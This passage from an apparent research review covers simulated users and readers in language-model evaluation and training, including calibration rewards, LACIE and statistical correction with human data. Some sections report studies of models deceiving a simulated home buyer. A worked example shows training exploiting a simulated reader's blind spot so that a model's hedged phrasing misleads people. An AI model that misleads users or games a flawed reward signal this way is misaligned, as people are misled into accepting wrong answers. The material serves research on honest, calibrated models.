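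The profiles capture how people write but not what they know, so they are unlikely to prevent knowledge leakage. With the profiles, the match on technical knowledge in conversations about technology fell from 99% to 89%, because an instruction to use technical terms accurately made some simulated users more expert than the real person had been in that conversation.

Zhu and colleagues also tried the profiles on the customer-service benchmark. The agent's success fell by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 points on shopping tasks, which they interpret as a sign that the test was more realistic. But the change ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3, depending on which model played the customer. No people did the tasks for comparison, so the lower scores could mean that the simulated customers were more realistic or just more confusing.

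The same question arises with simulators that developers train to write like users. *Flipping the Dialogue* reports that better assistants make worse simulated users, and that GPT-4o's score in coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when a purpose-built simulator replaced an ordinary one. But in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, four specialised simulators also lowered the agent's success rate, to below its rate with human users, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions. All four scored well below the best general-purpose models for realism.

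A simulation can also give a useful result that doesn't depend on how well it imitates users. *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, used a model's judgments of which passages were relevant to rank search systems. The rankings were similar to those from official assessors, with a rank correlation of up to 0.91, and they held even without a persona. When the same model played a user, it wrote messages of 37.5 words on average, compared with 12.8 for real users, and its queries almost never found the passages that real users' queries did. Because the model imitated users poorly, its success in ranking systems is not evidence of how people would react to them.

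### Simulated conversations, human impressions

Researchers can avoid simulating people's impressions altogether by using simulated users only to keep a conversation going. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this to measure how often assistants act like people, for example by claiming feelings or a childhood. Their method has three steps:

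1. A simulated user talks to the assistant for five turns about subjects such as friendship or planning a trip. Each assistant has 960 such conversations.
2. Three model judges look for 13 kinds of humanlike behaviour in the assistant's messages, and a behaviour counts if two of them find it. A simple word count covers a fourteenth, the use of "I" and similar pronouns.
3. Real people talk to assistants that differ in how often they show these behaviours, and report how human the assistants seem.

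The simulated user was useful because many of the behaviours took time to appear. Nine of the 14 behaviours first appeared in the second turn or later in at least half of the conversations where they occurred. A test with single questions would have missed these cases.

In the last step, 1,101 people talked for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first instructed to behave in a very humanlike way and the second in a less humanlike way. On average, people rated the first version 4.0 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. They also used more human terms when describing the first version in their own words. The automated count had shown the same difference between the versions, so in this case it correctly predicted which one people would find more human.

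The experiment compared two versions that the researchers had deliberately made very different, so it doesn't show that the count could rank ordinary assistants. The four assistants that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had similar profiles. The researchers also didn't measure trust or reliance, and the REL-A.I. greetings show that reliance may change little when an agent's manner changes.

The method should still work for flattery, because flattering statements are also visible in the text. Cheng and colleagues did something similar. They used a model judge to count how often assistants endorsed users' actions, then tested how such endorsements affect people. An evaluator could use simulated users to measure how often a new assistant flatters users over a long conversation, but would need human participants to learn whether the flattery leads people to accept more of its wrong answers.

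## Training and scoring honesty against a simulated reader

Developers can also use simulated readers to train a model, rewarding it according to what a reader comes to believe. Training takes many thousands of reactions, so the reader is usually another language model. Some tests of deception similarly score a model by how far a simulated listener's beliefs end up from the truth.

### Calibrated for a particular reader

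Ordinary calibration compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, compare the reader's confidence with accuracy instead. In their account, a model writes a paragraph z, and a reader f later faces a question x that the paragraph helps to answer. The reader's forecast, f(x, z), gives each possible answer a probability. The model is linguistically calibrated for reader f if f's forecasts are calibrated. In the version that Band and colleagues measure, this means that for every probability β,

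P(reader's top answer is right | reader gives it probability β) = β

Whether a model is well calibrated depends on the forecasts a reader makes from its answers. Suppose a model labels every answer certain and is right 60% of the time. A newcomer who takes it at its word will expect every answer to be right, so the model is badly calibrated for that reader. It is well calibrated for a regular user who has learned to give each answer a 60% chance. A score from a simulated reader therefore applies to people only if their forecasts would be similar to the simulated reader's.

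Calibration alone doesn't make reliance well placed. A model that is right 60% of the time and expresses 60% confidence in every answer is calibrated, but its users can't tell which 40% of the answers are wrong. Band and colleagues acknowledge this problem and check that their model leads readers to a wide range of confidence levels.

An argument for calibrated readers comes from decision theory. If a reader's forecasts are calibrated, the reader can find the best cut-off for accepting an answer by weighing the expected loss from a mistake against the loss from not answering. This result applies only to readers who follow that rule, and people often don't.

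### Rewarding the reader's forecast

To train a model towards this goal, Band and colleagues reward it with the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the right answer, y:

reward = log f(x, z)_y

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the one the model favours is right 60% of the time. If the model's wording leads the reader to assign that answer a 90% probability, the average reward is 0.6 × log 0.9 + 0.4 × log 0.1 = −0.98. If the reader assigns it 60%, the average is 0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.4 × log 0.4 = −0.67, the highest possible. The reward therefore favours wording that gives the reader the right amount of doubt.

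Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, to write paragraphs with phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence". They first had Claude 2.0 play the reader and told it to ignore its prior knowledge. Because calling Claude throughout training would have been expensive, they then trained two smaller models to reproduce its forecasts, one to list the possible answers in a paragraph and the other to give each a probability. Llama therefore learned from an imitation of Claude, which was standing in for human readers.

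The check of Claude against human readers used 1,008 questions, each with paragraphs from three models. The table gives the correlations between readers' confidence for two of these models. The human figures come from a 5% sample.

| Model that wrote the paragraph | Between human readers | Between people and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the reader's forecasts | 0.886 | 0.626 |
| Trained only to imitate summaries with stated confidence | 0.719 | 0.618 |

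People agreed with one another more than with Claude, especially about the model trained on the reader's forecasts. For a third model, trained only to be accurate, the reported correlation between people and Claude is 0.993. But Band and colleagues fixed the simulated confidence at 100% for that model, and an ordinary correlation with a constant is undefined. The figure probably means that people also treated nearly all of the model's plain statements as certain.

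The human readers were also unusually careful. Of 117 applicants, 15 passed two qualifying rounds, and Band and colleagues later dropped five of them because their agreement with Claude had fallen sharply. Dropping them would tend to raise the agreement between people and Claude. The readers were also told to interpret the paragraphs literally and given examples with numerical confidence. With these readers, the model trained against the simulated reader was about as accurate as the model trained only for accuracy and produced better calibrated forecasts. Training against a simulated reader can therefore help people who read as instructed, but ordinary users may not read that way.

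In another test, on biographies, Claude interpreted verbal hedges using a table that set "likely" at 75% and "possible" at 30%. No people took part, so the test can't show how well the method handles readers who disagree about what such words mean.

### LACIE

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, used a simpler reaction, in which a simulated listener either accepts or rejects an answer. Their method has four steps:

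1. A speaker model answers each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times, in a sentence or two that should convey its confidence.
2. The researchers mark each answer right or wrong using the answer key.
3. A listener model gives its probability of accepting each answer. Anything above the median probability, 0.66, counts as accepted.
4. The researchers pair up answers to the same question and train the speaker to favour the better one in each pair.

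Their order of preference is

right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right and rejected > wrong and accepted

The training scores a confident right answer the same as a wrong answer that the listener rejects. It scores a wrong answer that the listener accepts lowest, so it penalises overreliance more than underreliance.

The listener was a copy of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, prompted to pretend that it knew nothing about the world. This did not work well. When the same model played both speaker and listener, the listener accepted most answers, apparently because it would have given the same ones. Knowledge leakage usually makes a simulated reader too sceptical of wrong answers, but this listener shared the speaker's mistakes and accepted them too readily.

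Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore replaced the answer with a blank before the listener saw it. Given "I'm 100% sure that ___ wrote Paradise Lost", the listener has to rely mostly on tone. They removed only exact matches, so a paraphrase or a telling detail could still reveal the answer. The published prompt also has a separate field for the final answer, which would reveal it unless the researchers blanked that too. Even complete removal has a drawback, because the listener can't notice that an answer is implausible, as a person might.

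Training had side effects that the listener didn't penalise. Asked when the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, the trained model gave the right month and 100% confidence, then added "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that users may find this tone rude.

### One model, two audiences

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested Mistral-7B with both the simulated listener and people, before and after training. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the audience accepts.

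| Mistral-7B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, simulated listener | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Precision, people | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Recall, simulated listener | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Recall, people | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Precision rose by similar amounts in both tests, but recall fell by 21 points with the simulated listener and only 3 with people. A developer with only the simulated results would have thought training caused much more underreliance than it did in the human test.

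Well-placed choices by human readers rose from 52% to 69% after the model was trained, mainly because people accepted fewer wrong answers. They accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers (76%) before training and 17 of 41 (41%) afterwards. Their acceptance of right answers barely changed, from 31 of 37 to 30 of 37. Some of the improvement may come from "I don't know" answers, which the model gave to 25% of questions in the automatic test after training, compared with 1% before.

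This evidence is encouraging but limited. Only five annotators took part, and after the researchers excluded questions that annotators already knew, 79 answers remained from the original model and 78 from the trained one. If each decision is independent, the standard error of the change in recall is about 9 points, so the human results can't rule out a fall of nearly 20 points. Five annotators also provide little evidence about how much readers differ.

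The two tests also used different mixes of questions. For the human test, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues chose questions that the original model had answered correctly half the time, spreading them evenly across the listener's acceptance scores. Precision depends on how many answers are right, so it isn't directly comparable between the two tests. People also saw the answers that the researchers had hidden from the listener.

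The annotators' instructions also matched the training goal. Annotators lost a full point for accepting a wrong answer but only half a point for rejecting a right one. Users who would rather accept a wrong answer than reject a right one might respond differently.

People saw only the original model and the fully trained one, so the human test doesn't show how much the simulated listener contributed. In the automatic test, training for correctness alone raised precision from 0.56 to 0.63, about half of the full gain. The listener mattered more on a measure of how well acceptance probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. Training for correctness alone raised this measure from 0.54 to 0.58, and adding the listener raised it to 0.74.

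### Later methods

Some later methods avoid the problem of an unrealistic simulated reader by not using a reader at all. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) scores the confidence a model states, using a rule from the same family as Band and colleagues' reward. *ConfTuner* (2025), which also trains models to state their confidence, criticises LACIE for relying on a model's inaccurate judgments of which answers sound confident. Tao and colleagues trained models to hedge using fixed bands, such as 60% to 80% for moderate confidence. These methods can make a model's statements more accurate, but they don't test how readers interpret those statements.

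*Reliable Decision Making via Calibration Oriented Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) presents a method that improved the decisions of a simulated user who receives retrieved documents. Because people with different knowledge might decide differently, the researchers repeated the test with two other models as the user, and the method still did better than the alternatives. This makes it less likely that the result depended on how one model behaves, but all the simulated users were language models.

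*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) allows for disagreement between readers. It describes how confident an answer sounds to them as a distribution, with an average and a concentration that increases as readers agree more. The system adjusts the average to match how often such answers are right, finds hedges that produce a distribution close to the adjusted one, and has a language model rewrite the answer with those hedges.

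They also introduce a penalty for misleading readers:

penalty = concentration × KL(belief after learning the truth ‖ belief before)

The penalty is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is large when readers confidently agree on something false. It was 2.93 for one set of wrong answers, where perceived confidence averaged 81% and readers agreed strongly, and 0.49 for another, where perceived confidence averaged 66% and readers agreed little. If simulated readers agree with each other more than people do, as they often have in tests of hedging words, the penalty will be distorted even if their average perceived confidence is right.

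The readers in this study were three small models, each of which scored every answer three times. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ratings that Tao and colleagues had collected. But the prompt gave the models that source's average ratings and standard deviations for hedges, so the test partly measured how well they could use those figures. The correlation also doesn't show whether the three models disagree as much as people do, which matters because the method relies on disagreement.

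The rewriting reduced the calibration error by up to 58%, as measured with the same three models. No people read the rewritten answers. Leakage could have inflated the improvement, though there is some evidence against a large leak. Before rewriting, the simulated readers' scores were no better or barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones on two of the three question sets (0.50 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance), and somewhat better on the third (0.62).

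### Deception as a change in belief

True statements can mislead people, and false ones don't always do so. Tests of deception deal with this in different ways, and two of them don't need a simulated listener. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compares a model's rating of how likely its answer is to be true with how firmly the model would defend that answer. *AgentDecept* (2026) checks what an AI agent told its user against the record of what the agent did.

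Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure the effect on a listener instead. They had pairs of models hold four kinds of conversation, such as a seller trying to persuade a buyer to view a house. The listener had no instructions to suspect deception. The researchers described the truth as a list of facts, each either true (1) or false (0), and another model estimated how strongly the listener believed each one. They call their measure belief misalignment:

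misalignment = (1/n) × (Σᵢ |φᵢ − bᵢ after| − Σᵢ |φᵢ − bᵢ before|)

where φᵢ is the truth about fact i, bᵢ is the listener's belief in it, and n is the number of messages from the speaker.

Suppose a house has no garage, but the buyer is 50% sure that it has one. If the seller mentions "plenty of room for your cars" and the buyer's belief rises to 90%, its distance from the truth grows from 0.5 to 0.9, so the message causes a misalignment of 0.4. A judge looking only for false statements might miss this.

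The sum can also hide deception. If the same message truthfully mentions a garden, and the buyer's belief that there is one also rises from 50% to 90%, the two changes cancel and the misalignment is zero. Silence also scores zero if it leaves the buyer's beliefs unchanged. In *AgentDecept*, by contrast, concealing a known and important fact counts as deception if it leaves the user with a false understanding.

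The measure depends on both the speaker and the listener, as calibration for a reader does. In the house conversations, the version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to follow instructions scored 0.67 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.20 for the version without that training. A more suspicious buyer might have narrowed the gap. One advantage of using an invented house is that the listener can't know the facts from its training data.

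To check the measure, Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate 60 conversations from 1 to 5 for deceptiveness and compared those ratings with five automatic measures.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Size of the change in belief, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Share of messages judged deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of messages judged false | 0.609 |
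| Average rating of deceptiveness by a model judge | 0.584 |

Both measures based on a listener's beliefs did better than the three based on a judge's verdicts. The order of the top two is uncertain because, with 60 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87.

More importantly, people rated how deceptive the conversations were, not what they believed about the house. The check is therefore evidence that belief misalignment predicts how deceptive people find a conversation, but it doesn't show that the simulated buyer believes what a real buyer would. To test that, researchers would have to ask people, before and after they talk to the seller, how likely the house is to have a garage.

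Abdulhai and colleagues also used belief misalignment as a training penalty. In the house conversations, their best model had a belief misalignment of 0.11, 78% lower than the 0.49 of an instruction-tuned model of the same size. It also did worse at the task, scoring 0.40 compared with 0.53. They used the same measure to train the model and to score it, and people did not assess the trained model. It may have become more honest, or it may partly have learned wording that misleads people but not the simulated buyer.

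### How training finds a reader's mistakes

A simulated reader accurate enough for testing may not be accurate enough for training. In a hypothetical example, a model gets a certain kind of question wrong 70% of the time and can phrase its answer in two ways. Neither people nor the simulated reader can tell when the answer is wrong.

| Invented figures | Simulated reader accepts | People accept | Cases where the answer is wrong and people accept it |
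|---|---|---|---|
| First phrasing | 10% | 12% | 0.7 × 12% = 8.4% |
| Second phrasing | 12% | 65% | 0.7 × 65% = 45.5% |

Suppose the developer uses a logarithmic reward and treats the simulated reader's acceptance rate as its confidence that the answer is right. The answer is right 30% of the time, so the second phrasing's 12% acceptance rate is slightly closer to the truth than the first's 10%. The second phrasing therefore gets a higher average reward (−0.73 rather than −0.76), and training gradually moves the model towards it. This shift raises false acceptance from 7% to 8.4% of cases in the simulation, but from 8.4% to 45.5% among people.

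If the same reward had been calculated from people's reactions, the first phrasing would have scored higher than the second (−0.73 against −0.86), so the fault is in the simulated reader rather than the reward. For instance, the second phrasing might put its hedge at the end of a long, detailed answer, where a language model takes it into account but most people miss it.

Checking the simulated reader before training might not reveal the problem. If the untrained model used the second phrasing 1% of the time, the reader's average error would be 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 53, or about 2.5 points. After training, the model would use the second phrasing nearly all the time, and the average error would approach 53 points. This can happen without any search for the reader's mistakes, because training favours whatever phrasing earns more reward, even if it does so only because the reader is wrong about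 it.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this problem in practice. They trained copies of a small assistant in conversations with different simulated users, while model judges scored the conversations. Then 283 people used the assistants for writing tasks and chose between their replies.

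| Simulated user during training | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the user trained on real messages | People preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| A model told to play a user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| A model trained on real users' messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points in conversations with that user, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the untrained one. The two trained assistants also scored almost the same with the role-playing user, so those scores couldn't show which one people would prefer. With a different simulated user, their scores differed by nearly 10 points. Unlike in the invented example, training with the unrealistic role-playing user did people no measurable harm. However, the study measured people's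 preferences for help with writing, so it can't show whether either assistant led people to accept more mistakes.

Developers can make it harder for a model to exploit the simulated reader. Band and colleagues penalised their model for moving too far from its starting point, which limits how far it can exploit the reader but also how much it can improve. Another option is to keep updating the model that gives the reward. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes training a simulated user to fool a second model, which was trained to distinguish it from real users. When the researchers trained the second model only once, the simulated user learned to exploit that model's flaws and became easier to tell apart from real people. Retraining the second model as the simulated user's training went on prevented this.

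Developers can also test the trained model with simulated readers that played no part in its training, as Suh and colleagues did. This works only if the new readers don't share the old one's mistakes. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains AI agents with simulated users and tests them on nine others, warns that simulators from different model families may share biases. In the invented example, nine readers that all noticed the final hedge would approve the second phrasing, even though it misleads people. To catch this, people would need to read answers the model wrote after training, because its earlier answers would rarely contain that phrasing.

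## Using human data to check and correct simulated readers

Most of the simulated readers described so far had little information about the people they stood for. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) gave a model far more information. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. In the study's current version, Claude Opus 5.5 then answered as each of them.

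| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, or average choice in games | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The interviews and surveys helped the simulations predict opinions much more accurately. An earlier version of the study is known for finding that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves, a figure Hullman and colleagues quote. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because on the current numbers, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% (59.3 ÷ 79.5).

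The games are closer to reliance, because participants' choices cost or earned them money. The extra information didn't help in the games, and the simulated players' choices were closer than people's to those that earn the most. If reliance works the same way, an interview would help a model predict whether someone says they trust chatbots, but not whether they act on a wrong answer.

### Forecasting experiments and surveys

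Park and colleagues' simulations ranked the effects of the five experiments well, with a correlation of 0.92, but the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times too large. GPT-4's forecasts for 70 American experiments show the same pattern, and Shao and colleagues improved them by rescaling. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, reports that the 70 experiments involved almost 120,000 people and that GPT-4 overestimated the effects about twofold. Averaging the forecasts of models and people was more accurate than using either alone.

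Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers and had 45 models predict what share of people chose each option. Their score is

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people ÷ uniform guess's distance from people)

where distance is the total variation distance and a uniform guess gives every option the same share. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2025, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Claude did well on American opinion surveys (67) and badly on choices between gambles (5.5). The difference isn't simply between opinions and choices, though, because it scored 71 on one set of moral dilemmas and −38 on another.

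One dataset asked people to pick the right answer to factual questions, and Claude scored 57 at predicting their answers. This is mildly encouraging about knowledge leakage, because a model may predict some human mistakes when it estimates percentages instead of playing a person. However, it would also score well on questions that most people get right.

Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions where people agreed and worsened them where people were most divided. The effect turned from positive to negative at about 0.8 on a scale of disagreement (normalised entropy) from 0 to 1. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 64% of participants relied on "I believe it's", a split that scores 0.94 and so falls in the range where training made predictions worse. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) argues that many failures of simulation come from asking assistants to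 play users, and that researchers should use models without assistant training. But the best such model in SimBench scored only 15.9 overall, so dropping that training isn't enough by itself.

None of these studies tests predictions about reliance on AI, where a person reads an AI system's answer and decides whether to check it. SimBench contains only single questions with fixed options.

### Correcting a simulated rate

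A simulation that is usually right can still give a badly wrong estimate. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a model's labels matched human ones 90% of the time, but a regression using those labels was about 30% off. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a way to correct for a model's errors without knowing their cause. Researchers run the model on many items, collect human responses on a few, and use those few to estimate the model's average error.

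Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often users accept an assistant's wrong answers. Simulated readers see 10,000 wrong answers and accept 40% of them. People see another 200, chosen at random, with one person judging each, and accept 62%. Simulated readers accept 45% of the same 200. The simulation is therefore 17 points too low on the shared answers, and adding those points to the large run gives

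corrected estimate = 40% + (62% − 45%) = 57%

The corrected estimate is lower than the 62% observed among people because the simulated readers accepted 5 points fewer of the other 10,000 answers than of the 200 shared ones. This suggests that the 200 happened to be unusually convincing. The correction assumes that people's acceptance rate would also have been 5 points lower on the rest.

How seriously to take that hint depends on how closely simulated reactions follow human ones. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ:

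corrected estimate = 62% − λ × (45% − 40%)

With λ = 1 the estimate is 57%, and with λ = 0 the evaluator ignores the simulation and reports 62%.

### What the correction saves

If simulated data are so plentiful that the 40% has almost no sampling error, the variance of the corrected estimate is

(σ_H² + λ²σ_S² − 2λρσ_Hσ_S) / n

Here n is the number of human responses, σ_H and σ_S are the standard deviations of the human and simulated responses, and ρ is the correlation between them. The variance is smallest when λ = ρσ_H/σ_S, and putting that weight into the formula leaves

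σ_H²(1 − ρ²) / n

An estimate from the n human responses alone would have a variance of σ_H²/n. Adding the simulation multiplies that variance by 1 − ρ², which makes the estimate as precise as one from n/(1 − ρ²) human responses alone.

| Correlation between human and simulated responses | Variance left | What 200 human responses are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 200 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 220 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 267 |
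| 0.8 | 36% | 556 |

A weak simulation does little to reduce the number of human responses needed. At a correlation of 0.3, the best weight in the example is about 0.29, which gives an estimate of 60.5% rather than 57%. A weight of 1 would make the estimate less precise, reducing the 200 responses to the equivalent of about 139.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derive the same result for comparing translation systems. Their formula also covers simulations of limited size. With 800 simulated answers beyond the shared 200, a correlation of 0.8 would make the 200 human responses as informative as 410. The formula squares the correlation, so a simulated reader that tends to reject what people accept can also help if its answers get a negative weight.

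Adding simulated data to human data has so far produced modest gains. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data was as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of 13%, which implies a correlation of about 0.35 between the simulated and human decisions. Hullman and colleagues also report gains of up to 14% for *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), which applied the method to two large surveys.

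Better models may not raise these gains much, because individual decisions are hard to predict. Suppose people accept 62% of wrong answers on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across answers. A simulation that predicted every answer's exact rate would still have a correlation of only 0.31 with single yes-or-no decisions. Doing better would also require a lot of information about the individual readers.

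Gao and colleagues' analysis of differences between systems implies that an evaluator testing a hedge needs the hedge's effects on simulated readers to correlate with its effects on people. A simulated reader might predict well which answers people accept but predict poorly how a hedge changes their acceptance, and it would then hardly reduce the amount of human data needed. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when several such corrections improve precision and provides software for dividing a budget between people and simulations.

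### When the correction goes wrong

The main assumption is that the answers people judge represent the answers the evaluator cares about. If the 200 answers people judge are trivia and the 10,000 the evaluator cares about are medical advice, the correction works only if the simulation makes the same error on both. Suppose the simulated figure is 17 points too low on trivia but 30 points too low on medical advice. The evaluator would add only 17 points and report 57% when the true figure was 70%, and the confidence interval would not account for the difference. The people judging the answers must also represent the users. An evaluator can oversample some kinds of answer, but has to know by how much and weight the results accordingly.

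Right and wrong answers also need separate corrections, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total. In the earlier invented example where they cancelled exactly, correcting only the total would have changed nothing.

The simulator must not have been trained or tuned on the human responses used to correct it. If someone tries 20 prompts on the same 200 human answers and keeps the prompt that fits best, the remaining error will look smaller than it is on new answers. The usual confidence intervals also rely on approximations that can fail with only a few dozen responses. Even when every assumption holds, corrected estimates are right only on average over many samples, so any one of them can be wrong.

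Researchers can instead use human data to improve the simulator. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. The training made their strongest model's predictions for entirely new studies 36% more aligned with human answers. However, such training can reduce average error without capturing how people differ. When Park and colleagues trained a smaller model on other participants' choices, its average error in the economic games fell to 0.24, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer.

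### A sound check

A correction applies to the kinds of answer that people have judged. An evaluator who wants to use a simulated reader on new wordings or new assistants needs to test it on some that played no part in building it. A sound check could run like this:

1. Decide which users, subjects, cues and AI systems the evaluation should cover, and draw answers at random from that range, with plenty of wrong ones.
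2. Set aside some cues and some systems entirely before writing the simulator's prompt.
3. Assign people to wordings at random and record whether they accept or check each answer. Measure their trust separately.
4. Show simulated readers the same answers in the same wordings, and calculate the error for right and wrong answers separately.
5. Report each error next to the human replication baseline and the error of predicting no effect.
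6. Repeat the comparison for each group of users.

Setting aside individual answers for testing doesn't show whether a simulator can handle new scenarios. If the same ten hedges appear in both the development and test data, a good result shows only that the simulator can handle those ten, though that may be all an evaluator needs. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that listed every scenario of interest, sampled some at random, and used one part of the sample to choose prompts and another to measure accuracy. This method works even if the model has memorised some scenarios, but it doesn't support claims about scenarios outside the list. They also cite a review in which only one of 53 studies compared a model's predictions on new scenarios with human predictions.

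Before paying any participants, an evaluator can reverse a cue and check whether the simulated effect changes as expected. Li and Ji did this with climate messages. When they reversed an argument from scientific consensus, its simulated effect on belief fell by 4.5 points, as expected. But its effect on behaviour fell by only 1.3 points, and rose by 3.5 points when they removed the argument's persuasive force without reversing it. A simulated reader whose reliance responded this erratically to "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure" would fail this check.

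When results are reported by group, each group needs its own baseline. In Park and colleagues' survey data, accuracy differed by 5.2 points between the best- and worst-predicted political groups, but people's consistency with their own earlier answers differed by the same amount. Other gaps probably do reflect the models. In SimBench, scores fell by 9.9 points when models had to predict the answers of people with a particular level of religious practice, although Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed most.

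Checking a simulation's accuracy for small groups requires collecting more human data, because small samples vary by chance. If two human samples each contain 50 decisions from the same group, and the group's true acceptance rate is 62%, the two samples' rates will differ by about 8 points on average. An 8-point gap between the simulated and human rates could therefore be due to chance, and the check could miss a real simulation error of that size.

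### What conversation logs can add

Records of real conversations show how people respond when they haven't been recruited for a study. Biswas and Lin had a model label users' replies to checkable claims and recommendations. In 28.7% of cases, the user either checked the answer, by asking for a source or confirmation, or challenged it. In the rest, the user carried on, which was counted as accepting the answer.

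Uncertain wording made little difference to how users responded. After Biswas and Lin adjusted for topic, length and other features, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher for answers that contained uncertain wording, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. In REL-A.I., by contrast, hedges cut reliance from around 90% to around 10%. The two results could both hold, because an uncertain phrase is much less noticeable in a long answer than when it is all the reader sees, and because assistants may hedge on questions that users would approach differently anyway.

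Logs also help in judging how much simulated users should vary. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the most sceptical tenth of users questioned more than 70% of answers. If every simulated user questioned 28.7% of answers, the simulation would match the average but not the variation between users.

But the logs don't record what users believed. Someone who reads advice about a medicine, types "thanks" and then rings a pharmacist counts as accepting the advice, and so does someone who moves on to another question because the answer was useless. Biswas and Lin needed a reply to label, so a user who closes the window in disbelief isn't counted. The logs also leave out clicks on sources and visits to other websites, so we can't tell from them whether a user relied on an answer or checked it elsewhere.

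The labels also don't show whether the assistant was right, so they can't directly measure whether reliance was well placed. The labels are uncertain too. One person reviewed a sample and agreed with 89% of the labels for checking and 92% of those for challenging, but nobody measured how many checking or challenging replies the model had missed.

Conversation logs may be most useful for choosing what to show people. If an evaluator samples real answers from logs, establishes which are right and then recruits people to judge them, the human sample resembles everyday use, at least for users who share their conversations. This makes the correction's central assumption easier to defend. *The Decision to Verify* adds another kind of missing data by recording the pages its participants visited.

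### When the human data are poor

One objection is that human studies are unreliable as a standard. Many are small and use artificial tasks, and participants may hardly be paying attention. Hullman and colleagues note that few of the validation studies they examined considered errors in the human data.

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) shows how far simulated results can differ from human ones. Participants edited AI-written summaries for a particular audience, using a system designed to learn their preferences. In the simulation, both learning methods outperformed a non-learning system after a single round. Among people, only one method improved over time, and its eight participants seemed mostly to be deleting sentences. The human groups had only 8 to 13 people each, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement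 came from the simulation.

Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 people and kept 30. They excluded 12 who didn't finish, 18 who finished too quickly to have read everything, and 16 who left the first summary unchanged, which they took as a sign of carelessness. Their conclusions held up under looser exclusion rules. In a study of reliance, however, excluding people for leaving the first summary unchanged would badly distort the results, because it would remove those who accept whatever the AI writes.

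Poor human data are a reason to collect better human data, not to trust an unchecked simulation. In the worked example, the simulation missed the human acceptance rate by 17 points. If the true rate is 62%, an estimate from five independent human decisions would be off by about the same amount on average. Asking 200 people reduces the average error to under 3 points, but running the same simulation 200 times doesn't reduce its bias.

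The objection about artificial tasks is harder to answer, because correcting a simulation with data from a trivia game brings it closer to how people behave in trivia games, where checking takes no effort and mistakes do no harm. If people behave differently in everyday use, the corrected estimate will be wrong in the same way as the experiment. Adding participants won't fix this error, but using a task where checking takes effort and mistakes have consequences might.

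Evaluators can easily measure the noise in their human data by splitting participants at random and comparing the halves. This won't show how much the result depends on who took part. That dependence may explain why Rathi and colleagues' bilingual speakers relied on confident English phrases so much less than earlier participants had.
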